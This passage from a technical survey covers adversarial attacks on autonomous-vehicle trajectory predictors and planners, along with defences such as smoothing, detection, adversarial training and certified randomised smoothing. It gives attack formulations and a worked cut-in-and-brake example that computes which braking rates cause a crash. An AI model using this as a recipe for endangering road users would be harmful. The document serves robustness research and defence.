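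The MPC planner also left the road in 43 scenes without replanning and in 23 with it. The rule-based planner never left the road because it always keeps to the middle of its lane, but this also stopped it from avoiding head-on collisions.

Replanning roughly halved the harm, since a new forecast can correct an old one. The crash counts are hard to judge because the results do not include counts for the same scenes without an attack. Some crashes may also be artefacts of the replayed traffic, such as one in which the ego vehicle stops for a false forecast and another car hits it from behind.

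### Adapting the path to the car's speed

A sharp turn that is easy at 5 m/s may be impossible at 15 m/s, so a single fixed set of limits doesn't suit every scene. *SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds the path for each speed. It first searches for damaging positions within 1 metre of the originals, without checking whether a car could drive through them. It then adds the car's real position before the altered stretch and its first real position after it. A simulated driver follows the resulting rough path as closely as a car can.

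The driver uses pure pursuit, a standard steering method that aims for a point some distance ahead on the guide. If that point is a distance $L$ ahead and $e$ metres to the side of where the car is heading, the method asks for a curvature of

$$\kappa = \frac{2e}{L^2}.$$

Yin and colleagues set $L$ to the distance the car covers in two seconds, or $2v$ at speed $v$. For a path of curvature $\kappa$ to a point $e$ metres to the side, the sideways acceleration $v^2\kappa$ then equals $e/2$. A point 1 metre to the side requires 0.5 m/s² at any speed, though a faster car travels farther before reaching it. A limit on how quickly the curvature can change keeps the steering smooth.

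On 100 scenes each from nuScenes and Apolloscape, this attack raised the average ADE of GRIP++ and Trajectron++ by 120% and the FDE by 82%. None of its paths needed more than 1.8 m/s² of acceleration, whereas about 10% of the paths from the older position search needed more than 6 m/s², which Yin and colleagues take as the limit for an ordinary car.

Part of this may arise because the method spaces the new positions evenly along the rebuilt path, which appears to give the car a constant speed. If the real car was braking, its history no longer shows it, and any predictor would overestimate how far the car travels.

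### A past that no longer leads to the same future

Suppose a driver wants to turn left in front of an oncoming autonomous vehicle without that vehicle predicting the turn. An attack might alter the car's recent path until the predictor forecasts that the car will not turn. If the altered path leaves the car moving too fast or too badly placed to turn left, the forecast is correct. The attack will still be counted as a large success if the error is measured against the recorded left turn.

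Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) raised this objection to nearly all earlier attacks, because those attacks alter the past path but compare the forecast with the future that followed the original one. Yin and colleagues had joined their altered paths to the first real future position, but that leaves most of the manoeuvre unconstrained.

The answer from Schumann and colleagues is to change the accelerations and curvatures of the past and the future together. Each acceleration may change by up to 2 m/s² and each curvature by up to 0.05 per metre, within overall limits. The altered future starts where the altered past ends, so a past that rules out the original turn would push the future off the original path. To prevent this, the attack adds a penalty for each position,

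$$-\ln(0.9 - d),$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres from the original path. The penalty is 0.1 when $d$ is zero, 2.3 at 0.8 metres and 4.6 at 0.89 metres, and it grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0.9. That is the room on each side of a 1.7-metre car in a 3.5-metre lane. For the past, the standard version measures $d$ from where the car was at the same moment. For the future, only sideways distance counts, so the car may arrive early or late but must still make the turn.

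Schumann and colleagues also propose that studies report how realistic an attack is alongside the error it causes. They measure the largest and average shift of the past positions, and the average acceleration and curvature a driver would need to follow the shifted positions.

The test used Trajectron++ and 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator, with an autonomous vehicle approaching from the opposite direction. The predictor saw 1.2 seconds of history and forecast the next 1.2 seconds, at about the last moment when the ego vehicle could still stop before the junction. These are the averages for attacks that tried to maximise ADE:

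| What the attack changed | ADE | Largest shift of a past position | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | none | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions | 4.05 m | 0.77 m | 53 m/s² |
| Past positions, with limits from the dataset | 3.07 m | 0.71 m | 49 m/s² |
| Controls, with the future unconstrained | 1.03 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls, with the future constrained | 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² |

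The position attacks also required an average curvature of at least 20 per metre, equivalent to a turning radius of 5 centimetres or less. Making the path drivable removed about 70% of the error that the dataset-limited attack had added. Keeping the original turn possible removed most of the rest. This suggests that much of the harm in earlier studies came from inputs that no real car could produce.

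This comparison probably makes the older attack look worse, and the predictor look better, than they are. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator data include several collisions, with extreme accelerations and curvatures that widened the limits drawn from the dataset. On nuScenes and Apolloscape, only around a tenth of the older attack's paths failed the checks described above, although those checks used positions half a second apart.

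The 0.25-metre result also understates what a constrained attacker could do. When the attack aimed to maximise FDE under the same constraints, ADE reached 0.58 metres, so the search for the largest ADE had stopped well short of the worst case. The penalty may be partly responsible, because it discourages small shifts as well as those near the limit. The scores also compare the forecast with the original future, although the altered car would follow a slightly different one, and this difference could matter when errors are this small.

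Drivable attacks can also be stronger than this. In 2026, Schumann and colleagues used the same family of attacks to test a defence and found the rise from 0.12 to 4.99 metres on German roundabouts reported in the previous section. The left-turn result covers one manoeuvre and one predictor, with a forecast of only 1.2 seconds.

### Hiding a collision

An attack can make the predictor predict a collision that will not happen, or miss one that will. Schumann and colleagues tried both in the left-turn tests. Attacks of the first kind hardly worked, raising the share of forecasts with a collision from 1.5% to about 2%.

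The attack that hides a collision is designed to steer the altered future towards the ego vehicle while keeping the forecast close to the one the predictor would have made without an attack. With drivable paths, 72% of the altered futures hit the ego vehicle, but only 1.8% of the forecasts showed a collision. The ADE was about the same as without an attack, so a test that measures only ADE would have missed the problem.

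It is less clear that the predictor did anything wrong. The largest shift in the car's past averaged only 7 centimetres, so the driver behaved almost normally until the forecast and then headed for the ego vehicle. No predictor can infer a sudden decision from positions recorded before it. The collision count also assumes that the ego vehicle keeps to its recorded path for those 1.2 seconds. The experiment is better evidence that planners need to leave room for unexpected driving than that Trajectron++ has a particular flaw.

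### Attacks that need only a yes or no

All the attacks so far in this section use gradients. *DTP-Attack* needs only a yes or no for each path, and it reverses the usual problem. Instead of limiting the shifts and looking for the largest error, it fixes the error and looks for the smallest change that causes it:

$$\min_{X'}\ D(X, X') \quad \text{such that} \quad d(X') > \theta .$$

Here $X$ is the original path, $X'$ the altered one, $D$ the distance between them, $d$ the forecast error and $\theta$ the threshold for success. For example, the forecast has to be more than 2 metres too far to one side on average to fake a lane change, and more than 3 metres too far back or forward to fake braking or acceleration.

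The search tries random paths until one fools the predictor, even if it is far from the original. It moves that path towards the original until the attack is about to stop working. It then alternates between sideways steps, which change the path's shape while keeping it about as far from the original, and forward steps, which bring it closer. The search keeps a step only if the altered path still fools the predictor; otherwise, it tries a smaller one. In one Apolloscape scene, the distance from the original fell from 9.48 to 1.20 after 24 queries and to 0.29 after 2,007.

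In the main tests, the attacker could make 1,000 queries per scene. The attack succeeded in 76 to 81% of scenes against GRIP++ and against Trajectron++ without a map, compared with 41% for Trajectron++ with a map. An attacker without gradients can therefore produce a chosen type of error in most scenes if the predictor has no map.

The search does not enforce vehicle limits. It relies on the path being close to a real one, which does not guarantee that a vehicle could drive it, as the 20-centimetre jump in the previous section showed. However, the success rates count only paths that later passed a check on vehicle dynamics.

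The reported size of the changes, 0.12 to 0.45 metres, comes from separate runs designed to raise ADE or FDE, not from the runs used to calculate the success rates. The study also describes the figures as mean squared errors but gives them in metres. If they are in square metres, the typical shift was between 0.35 and 0.67 metres, which is much easier to notice.

In those separate runs, ADE rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value. These ratios depend heavily on the attacker's thresholds, because the search stops optimising for a larger error once the error passes them. On nuScenes the ADE threshold was 7.5 metres, and the two predictors without maps ended up at 8.15 and 8.27 metres. Trajectron++ with a map reached only 4.05 metres, so the attack must have fallen short of the threshold in many scenes.

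*DTP-Attack* also outperformed particle swarm search, but the comparison favoured *DTP-Attack*. The researchers first measured how large a change their own attack needed, then limited the other methods to changes of that size.

In practice, a real attacker would need a copy of the predictor to query in private for these yes-or-no answers. A driver on the road could watch whether the ego vehicle brakes, but could not replay the same traffic a thousand times with slightly different paths.

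### Choosing the false forecast

An attacker may want one particular forecast instead of the largest possible error, which may point away from the ego vehicle. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, let the attacker draw the desired forecast and then look for a past that produces it. Their attack, TA4TP, solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_{m=1}^{T} w_m \lVert \hat{p}_m(\Delta) - y_m \rVert ,$$

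where $\Delta$ is the list of shifts, $\hat{p}_m$ the forecast position at step $m$, and $y_m$ the position the attacker wants there. The weights $w_m$ add up to 1 and can make some steps more important than others. In the experiments they increased towards the end of the forecast, so reaching the right place mattered more than the route. One of their examples is a car whose driver wants the ego vehicle to expect it to accelerate into the gap ahead.

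Tan and colleagues tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on nuScenes and Apolloscape, without maps. The forecasts they chose as targets were on average 0.9 to 2.7 metres from the true paths. The attack brought the predictors' forecasts to within 0.03 to 0.28 metres of these targets, while random noise left them 1.0 to 2.3 metres away. The absolute values are doubtful, though, because Tan and colleagues report errors of 0.013 to 0.45 metres without an attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 1.3 to 5.5 metres for the same predictors and datasets. It is very unlikely that the two studies measured the same thing.

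The attack still works when the car strays slightly from the planned path. Tan and colleagues randomly shifted the car's positions by up to 2% of the distance between them, or 10 centimetres at 10 m/s, and the forecasts stayed within about half a metre of the targets. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. One path took 13 to 162 seconds to compute, far longer than the two or three seconds of history it covers. A shorter search took 4 to 39 seconds but was less accurate. Tan and colleagues suggest preparing a library of paths in advance, which would work only if the traffic during the attack resembled one of the prepared scenes.

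TA4TP shares the weaknesses of the earlier position attacks. It uses the 2022 limits on position, speed and acceleration, and Tan and colleagues leave drivable paths to future work. It also does not check whether the car can still complete its original manoeuvre. When the target is too extreme, such as a much higher speed than the car's history suggests, the attack fails unless the attacker relaxes the limits.

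### Giving the ego vehicle a false track

Driving a computed path precisely is difficult. An indirect attack avoids this by deceiving the sensors to create a false track, which does not have to be drivable because nobody drives it. Misleading lidar returns can make the detector place even a parked car slightly out of position. The tracking software records the error as movement, and the predictor forecasts that the car will pull out.

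In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on 100 nuScenes scenes with Trajectron++ and an MPC planner. They report a "collision rate" of up to 63%, which is the share of forecasts in which the parked car's predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's planned path. It counts false alarms, not crashes. With a smaller search, more than half of 400 plans changed to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

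They also recorded data with a real test car at 5 and 10 km/h and ran the driving software on the recordings. The plan changed by more than 1 metre in 18 of 20 trials. This is one of the few results in this field with real sensor data, but it is weak evidence for what would happen at normal road speeds.

The false position in that attack has its strongest effect at one moment, and the effect fades before and after. A year later, in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues spread the deception over five consecutive frames. In 50 nuScenes scenes, their attack's collision rate was 64%, compared with 42% for the 2024 method. Over four consecutive forecasts, their attack averaged 53% and the 2024 method 26%. This difference matters because a planner is more likely to act on a danger that persists.

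The newer method lost its advantage in collision rate when the predictor changed. Both groups prepared their attacks on Trajectron++ and then tested them on AgentFormer, where Lou and colleagues found a collision rate of up to 31%. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the newer method reached 26% and the 2024 method 28%, a difference of one scene. The newer method still shifted AgentFormer's forecasts closer to the ego vehicle's path, but most of its gain in apparent collisions was specific to the predictor it was designed for.

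Another indirect attack alters the map that a predictor uses. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) raised forecast errors by 29 to 110% with small map changes, though an attacker would need access to the server that supplies the map.

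## Defences for trajectory predictors

Almost all the traffic an autonomous vehicle meets is harmless, so a defence that makes ordinary forecasts much worse may do more harm than good. A fair test measures the error with and without an attack, and lets an attacker who knows about the defence compute a new path against it. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* that heuristic defences for other kinds of model have often failed that test. The defences in this section all assume that nobody has tampered with the training data.

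### Smoothing the observed track

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their attack made a car's acceleration change often, which is rare in normal driving. Their simplest defence replaces each recorded position $s_i$ with the average of itself and its two neighbours:

$$s'_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(s_{i-1} + s_i + s_{i+1}).$$

Averaging each position with its two neighbours removes most jitter but leaves steady drift unchanged. For example, if three consecutive sideways positions are 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2 metres, the middle one becomes 0.07 metres. If they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, the middle one stays at 0.2. Averaging therefore preserves real lane changes, but also any attack that follows a smooth path.

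On Apolloscape, smoothing the input tracks of predictors trained on raw tracks reduced the error under attack by 13% but raised the normal error by 28%, because the smoothed tracks no longer resembled the training data. Retraining the predictors on smoothed tracks, with random shifts added to half of the training trajectories, cut the error under attack by 26% and raised the normal error by 11%. The random shifts helped Trajectron++ most, while smoothing helped FQA, which relies on the last two positions.

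The attacker in these tests knew about the defence and computed gradients through the averaging step, so the 26% figure is fairly reliable for this attack. Results varied between scenes. In the fake lane change described earlier, retraining reduced the average leftward error from 1.27 to 0.91 metres. Smoothing also worked against the fake braking, which depended on small fluctuations in speed, but not against the hidden lane change.

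### Detecting suspicious tracks

Smoothing only suspicious tracks should avoid most of the loss of accuracy that smoothing causes on normal ones. To detect suspicious tracks, Zhang and colleagues tried a classifier that used the size and direction of a car's acceleration, and a rule that flags a track if its acceleration varies too much. The rule worked better. It caught 88% of adversarial tracks but also flagged 27% of normal ones, since ordinary drivers sometimes brake and accelerate unevenly. When the system smoothed only flagged tracks, the error under attack fell by 12% and the error without an attack rose by 6%.

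The 27% matters more than the 88%, because attacks are rare. Suppose one track in 10,000 is adversarial, which is probably far too high. Out of 10,000 tracks, the detector catches 0.88 adversarial ones on average and flags 9,999 × 0.27 ≈ 2,700 normal ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.88}{0.88 + 2{,}700} \approx \frac{1}{3{,}070},$$

or about one in 3,000. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 27% to about 0.009%. With ten normal cars in view, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%, if the alarms are independent.

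False alarms are tolerable in this design because the system responds only by averaging a few positions. Braking at every alarm would slow the vehicle too often to be practical.

The detector was also given an easier test than the smoothing. Zhang and colleagues describe no attack designed to keep the variation in acceleration below the detector's threshold, although an attacker who knew the rule could add it to the attack's other limits. Newer attacks may evade the detector even if they were not designed to. Schumann and colleagues chose drivable paths for their 2026 tests partly because simple filters do not easily detect them.

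A learned detector can use more information, such as the map and the surrounding traffic. Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023) built two in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*. The first learns from labelled examples to separate normal scenes from adversarial ones. The second learns only from normal driving. It compresses each track into a few numbers, including the driver's apparent intention and following distance in seconds, and tries to rebuild the track from them. A large rebuilding error suggests that the track is abnormal. Jiao and colleagues report that both detectors outperformed existing methods and could detect kinds of attack missing from their training data. But the attacks they describe are designed only to mislead the predictor, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work against an attacker who also tried to avoid detection.

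### Adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues decided against adversarial training because it is expensive and may protect only against the attacker's goal used in training. Later work found it much more effective than smoothing or detection. It solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L_\theta(X+\delta,\, Y)\Big].$$

Here $X$ is a recorded history, $Y$ the trajectory that followed, $\delta$ the attacker's shifts, $\epsilon$ the limit on them, and $L_\theta$ the forecast error of a model with weights $\theta$. The inner maximization is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked histories. Each change to the weights requires a new attack, so the two steps alternate throughout training.

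In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer this way on paths from their search over acceleration and curvature. The training lowered the ADE under that attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, but it made forecasts worse in normal traffic. The miss rate there (the share of cases in which the forecasts strayed too far from the true path) rose from 28.2 to 35.1%, and the share of forecasts that left the road rose from 4.7 to 8.1%. Under attack, the trained model's miss rate was 36.4%, only slightly higher than in normal traffic.

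Training on paths from the older position search gave worse results. The normal miss rate rose to 37.8%, and the error under that same search rose from 2.34 to 2.72 metres. Cao and colleagues suspect that unrealistic training paths are the cause.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, traced the problem to three causes and built a method called RobustTraj to fix them:

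- Many predictors use random numbers to produce a variety of forecasts. This randomness disturbs the gradient, so the attacks used in training are weak. RobustTraj replaces the random numbers with their most likely values while it computes an attack.
- If the histories are too unreliable, the model may learn to ignore them. RobustTraj penalises large changes in the model's internal summary of the history and also trains on unaltered tracks.
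- Adversarial training can overfit. RobustTraj adds varied but drivable paths to the training data.

On a reduced version of AgentFormer, the first change, removing the randomness from the training attacks, improved robustness most. Under an attack of up to 1 metre, it cut the error from 9.20 metres with plain adversarial training to 4.35 metres. The other changes cut this to 3.82 metres, but they mainly helped in normal traffic, where they lowered the error from 2.55 to 2.11 metres, close to the 2.05 metres of a model without adversarial training.

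The researchers also compared RobustTraj with the 2022 defences on the full AgentFormer, using nuScenes. The table gives the ADE in metres for the best of five forecasts. Both attacks could move each position by up to 1 metre, but only the first limited speed and acceleration.

| Defence | No attack | Attack of Zhang and colleagues | Attack without motion limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 3.34 | 8.57 |
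| Random shifts and smoothing in training | 2.13 | 3.44 | 6.62 |
| Detection and smoothing | 2.03 | 3.29 | 7.59 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.56 | 3.52 | 6.81 |
| RobustTraj | 1.95 | 2.21 | 2.86 |

The two older defences cut the error by 23% and 11% under the attack without motion limits, close to what Zhang and colleagues had found on Apolloscape. They were practically useless here against the more realistic attack, because their higher error on normal trajectories cancelled out the gain.

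RobustTraj reduced the error under both attacks, by 34% with the motion limits and 67% without them. Its headline result, a 46% reduction with a 3% loss in normal accuracy, comes from the attack without motion limits when it could move positions by at most half a metre. That attack may produce paths that no car could drive, so the 34% is probably a better guide to how RobustTraj would perform on a road.

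The attacker had full access to the trained model and used 20 search steps per attack, compared with two during training. More steps would have added little, so this was a serious test. But both attacks edit positions, so the results don't show how RobustTraj would perform against *AdvDO*'s search over acceleration and curvature.

In tests with AgentFormer connected to an MPC planner, the attack caused ten collisions with the ordinary model and none with RobustTraj. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A defence that failed in a quarter of such cases would still avoid all ten collisions about 6% of the time.

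Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, give the model extra labels that describe driving behaviour. They report that this reduces the impact of attacks by up to 73% and improves protection against attacks not used in training.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to each of many copies of the observed track, runs the predictor on every copy and combines the forecasts. Its main attraction is that it provides a mathematical limit on how far an attacker can move the combined forecast.

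Suppose the noise in each coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker can shift the track by at most $R$, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate shifts. The noisy copies of the original and altered tracks then form two identical clouds whose centres are at most $R$ apart. If $R$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the clouds mostly overlap. The predictor therefore receives nearly the same distribution of inputs from each, so the distribution of its forecasts can't change much, however erratic the predictor is.

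This can be made exact. Take any outcome, such as a forecast that crosses the lane line, and let $p$ be its probability over the noisy copies of the original track. After the attack its probability is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The worst case is an outcome that occurs for every input on one side of a flat boundary, when the attacker moves the cloud straight towards that side. The cloud then moves $R/\sigma$ standard deviations closer. For the outcome to reach a probability of one half, $p$ must have been at least $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ to begin with.

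The median of a forecast coordinate therefore has to stay between two percentiles of the original noisy forecasts:

$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)} \ \le\ \text{median after the attack}\ \le\ q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)} .$$

With noise of 0.2 metres and a total shift of 0.1 metres, the median forecast is bounded by the 31st and 69th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.4 metres to the right and 0.5 metres to the left of the car's lane centre, no attack of that size can move the median outside this range. More noise brings the percentiles closer together, but it spreads out the forecasts and makes them less accurate. A mean has a similar limit only if the forecasts are bounded, because a few extreme forecasts can move a mean any distance.

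Bahari and colleagues applied the median version to pedestrian predictors with $R$ = 0.1 metres. Without an attack, this raised EqMotion's final error only from 1.12 to 1.14 metres. The worst final error within the bounds averaged 2.07 metres. The bounds are loose, and in 57% of cases they contained at least one neighbouring pedestrian, whereas the forecasts led to a collision in 10.6%. A planner that avoided everything within the bounds would often give way unnecessarily.

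Bahari and colleagues also attacked the smoothed predictor directly, and its forecasts stayed within the bounds. The guarantee in principle covers any attacker, informed or not, as long as the shift is small enough. However, the bounds are approximate because Bahari and colleagues estimated the percentiles from 100 noisy copies.

### Randomised smoothing on vehicle predictors

In 2026, Schumann and colleagues tested randomised smoothing on vehicles, without calculating guaranteed bounds. They added noise to either positions or acceleration and steering, then averaged the forecasts from 20 noisy copies. The table shows the ADE in metres before and after smoothing, without retraining. For each predictor, it uses the setting that reduced the error under attack in every test, which was 0.25 metres of position noise for Trajectron++ and roughly equivalent noise in acceleration and steering for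 ADAPT.

| Predictor and traffic | No attack | Attack, 0.25 m limit | Attack, 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 → 0.34 | 4.99 → 1.41 | 6.34 → 2.71 |
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 → 1.16 | 1.87 → 1.51 | 2.95 → 1.43 |

Smoothing cut the error of Trajectron++ on roundabouts by 72% under the smaller attack, but it nearly tripled the error in normal traffic. It barely helped the model on left turns. Retraining Trajectron++ on tracks with noise in acceleration and steering lowered the error under attack on roundabouts further, to 0.49 metres, and the error in normal traffic was 0.38 metres.

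The wrong kind of noise can increase prediction error. When Trajectron++ was not retrained, the largest noise in acceleration and steering doubled its error under attack on roundabouts to 10.6 metres. Position noise of 0.25 metres nearly tripled ADAPT's error on roundabouts without an attack. Developers would have to test each predictor before choosing a noise setting.

Schumann and colleagues don't state whether they computed the attacks on the smoothed predictors or on the originals. The results are more consistent with attacks on the originals, or with a search that handled the noise poorly. An attacker who may move a car by 1 metre can always choose a path that stays within 0.25 metres, so a looser limit should never reduce the error. Yet ADAPT's error on left turns fell from 1.51 to 1.43 metres under the looser limit. With position noise of 1 metre, ADAPT's left-turn forecasts were more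 accurate under attack than with no attack. An attacker who took the smoothing into account could probably cause larger errors than the table shows.

### How certified distances compare with real attacks

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, use the same mathematics to answer a different question. They decide how wrong a forecast may be and calculate how far an attacker could shift the track before most of the noisy forecasts exceed that error. If a forecast has an acceptable error with probability at least $p$ under noise, most forecasts remain acceptable for any total shift up to

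$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This distance is the certified radius. The tests covered only pedestrians. The main example for the strictest version, which requires all of a model's possible forecasts to be acceptable, was one pedestrian's track with noise of 0.3 metres. Trajectron++ and the diffusion model MID each had a certified radius of 0.73 metres when the largest acceptable ADE was 2 metres. AgentFormer had no certified radius at that threshold, but its radius was 0.25 metres at a threshold of 3 metres and 0.70 metres at 5 metres. MemoNet's radius was 0.17 metres at a threshold of 3 metres.

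With 1,000 noisy copies, the method could not have returned more than 0.73 metres even if every forecast had been acceptable, so these two models may be more robust than the result shows. But an average error of 2 metres is large. It could put a pedestrian on the road instead of the pavement, and for a car it is more than half a lane width. The calculation also needs the true future path, so developers can use it for testing but a vehicle can't use it while driving.

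A certified radius covers the whole track, whereas attack studies usually limit the shift at each position. If an attacker moves each of $n$ positions by $d$ metres, the total shift is $d\sqrt{n}$. For the six positions in an Apolloscape history, the comparison looks like this:

| Shift | Total size |
|---|---|
| Certified by Bahari and colleagues | 0.10 m |
| Certified by *TrajRS*, all forecasts | 0.17 to 0.73 m |
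| Attack moving six positions by 0.2 m each | 0.49 m |
| Attack moving six positions by 1 m each | 2.45 m |

The best certified radius in the table would cover the 20-centimetre attack if a vehicle predictor could achieve it, but none is close to covering the 1-metre attack. Recording positions more often makes the problem harder, because the total shift grows with the number of positions moved. Apollo's predictor uses 20 positions, and moving each by 20 centimetres gives a total shift of 0.89 metres.

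*TrajRS* can certify larger shifts if only the best of 20 forecasts has to be acceptable. With 10,000 copies and 1 metre of noise, the formula allows a radius of up to about 3.2 metres, enough to cover the 1-metre attack. However, a planner can't identify which of the 20 forecasts is best.

The noise can also make predictions less accurate. With 1,000 copies, certifying a total shift of 2.45 metres would require noise of about 1 metre. In the 2026 vehicle tests, adding position noise of that size without retraining the models raised the normal error of Trajectron++ on roundabouts from 0.12 to 0.61 metres, and that of ADAPT on left turns from 1.17 to 6.58 metres.

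## Generating traffic that makes a planner fail

Even with a correct forecast, a planner may leave too little room to stop when a car cuts in a few metres ahead of the ego vehicle and brakes. Much of the research on adversarial traffic therefore targets the planner directly. The aim is to find paths that other road users could take that make the ego vehicle crash, brake violently or break traffic rules, whether or not the forecast is correct.

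A crash found this way doesn't show that prediction failed. Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, measured both collisions and forecast errors on planners that work from lidar data. For two of them, the adversarial traffic had these effects:

| Planner | Collisions within 5 s | Forecast error after 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| NMP | 14.5% → 42.2% | 2.80 m → 3.21 m |
| PLT | 12.1% → 31.6% | 3.32 m → 3.75 m |

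Collisions rose to between 2.6 and 2.9 times their normal rate, while forecast errors grew by only 13 to 15%, so the average forecast error was a poor guide to how many crashes to expect. It is averaged over the vehicles in view, so it could stay low even when the error for the car involved in a crash was large. Detection also got worse, and some crashes may have started because the system didn't detect a road user.

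### What the search minimises

The attacker chooses a list $u$ of accelerations and steering commands for the adversarial vehicle. Most methods look for something like

$$\min_{u}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(e_t(u),\, a_t(u)\big) + \lambda_1 C_{\text{road}}(u) + \lambda_2 C_{\text{others}}(u) + \lambda_3 C_{\text{motion}}(u).$$

Here $a_t$ is the adversarial vehicle at step $t$, $e_t$ is the ego vehicle, and $d$ is the gap between them. If the planner can react, the ego vehicle's position also depends on $u$. The three penalties discourage leaving the road, hitting other road users and moving implausibly, and the weights $\lambda$ set how much each one counts. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) used the first three terms and relied on a vehicle model to keep the motion plausible.

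The search minimises a distance because a crash-or-no-crash result doesn't show which way to move the car. The choice of measure matters a lot. For P3, another lidar-based planner, Wang and colleagues found that minimising the closest approach raised collisions only from 8.5% to 13.5%. Using a score that combined a collision cost with the plan's deviation from the human driver's path raised them to 32.0%.

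### A cut-in, step by step

The kinematic bicycle model treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel, neither of which slips sideways. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Adv-BMT*, use a simplified version, in which a car at $(x, y)$ with heading $\theta$ and speed $v$ moves as follows over a time $\Delta t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x' &= x + \bar v\cos\bar\theta\,\Delta t, & y' &= y + \bar v\sin\bar\theta\,\Delta t,\\
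\theta' &= \theta + \omega\,\Delta t, & v' &= v + a\,\Delta t.
\end{aligned}
$$

The controls are the acceleration $a$ and the yaw rate $\omega$, the rate at which the heading changes. The speed and heading halfway through the step are $\bar v = v + a\Delta t/2$ and $\bar\theta = \theta + \omega\Delta t/2$. In the full bicycle model, the yaw rate is $\omega = v\tan\phi / L$, where $\phi$ is the steering angle of the front wheel and $L$ is the distance between the axles, so a stationary car can't turn.

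Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s. The adversarial vehicle is in the lane to its left at the same speed, with its rear bumper 6 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. It steers right for one second, holds its heading for one second, and steers back for one second:

| Time | Yaw rate during the last second | Heading | Forward | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | 0 | 0 m | 0 m |
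| 1 s | −0.12 rad/s | −6.9° | 15.0 m | −0.9 m |
| 2 s | 0 | −6.9° | 29.9 m | −2.7 m |
| 3 s | +0.12 rad/s | 0 | 44.8 m | −3.6 m |

The car has moved 3.6 metres to the right, about the width of a lane. Its sideways acceleration never exceeded 15 × 0.12 = 1.8 m/s², and its front wheels turned only 1.3 degrees, given its 2.8-metre wheelbase. The ego vehicle has kept its speed and covered 45 metres, so the gap is now 5.8 metres.

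The adversarial vehicle then brakes. The ego vehicle responds one second later by braking hard, at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks to 2.8 metres before it opens again. At 3.5 m/s² it shrinks to 1.6 metres. At 4 m/s² the cars collide at less than 1 m/s, and at 5 m/s² they collide at 4.3 m/s. A search that tries slightly harder braking each time would get a smaller minimum gap with each trial and continue until it produced a crash.

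The predictor may have forecast the lane change perfectly. The planner's mistake was to follow another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 5.8 metres, or 0.4 seconds. Decelerating at 1 m/s² during the lane change would have added 4.5 metres to the gap and cut the ego vehicle's speed by 3 m/s. The next section discusses whether such a crash should count against the planner.

### Optimising the path directly

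AdvSim searches over the acceleration and curvature of a recorded vehicle's path, and can also shift its starting position, heading and speed. For each candidate path, it removes the vehicle from the recorded lidar data and inserts a simulated one on the new path, along with the shadow it casts on whatever is behind it. It then runs the whole driving system on the altered data, scores the resulting plan and uses the score to choose the next candidate.

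AdvSim, by Wang and colleagues, needs only the planner's output. Its main tests used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the path and tries the most promising candidates. In a comparison on the P3 planner, this caused collisions in 28.5% of scenes with 75 queries per scene, while a genetic algorithm reached 23.3% with 1,600 queries. AdvSim keeps the motion realistic by limiting the controls and rejecting any path that would hit another road user, or would hit the self-driving car if it followed the human driver's recorded path.

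The average collision rate across four planners rose from 13.9% in the original scenes to 32.8%. But each planner received one second of lidar data, produced a five-second plan and followed it to the end, without reacting to anything new. A car that behaved normally for that second and then swerved could therefore cause a collision that the planner would have braked to avoid if it could have updated its plan. The figures are better evidence that the plans were weak than of how often these systems would crash on a road.

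Altering more vehicles did little to increase collisions. On P3, the collision rate rose from 32.0% with one altered vehicle to 33.5% with two, then fell to 26.9% with five. Wang and colleagues suggest that plausible paths become harder to find for all the vehicles together.

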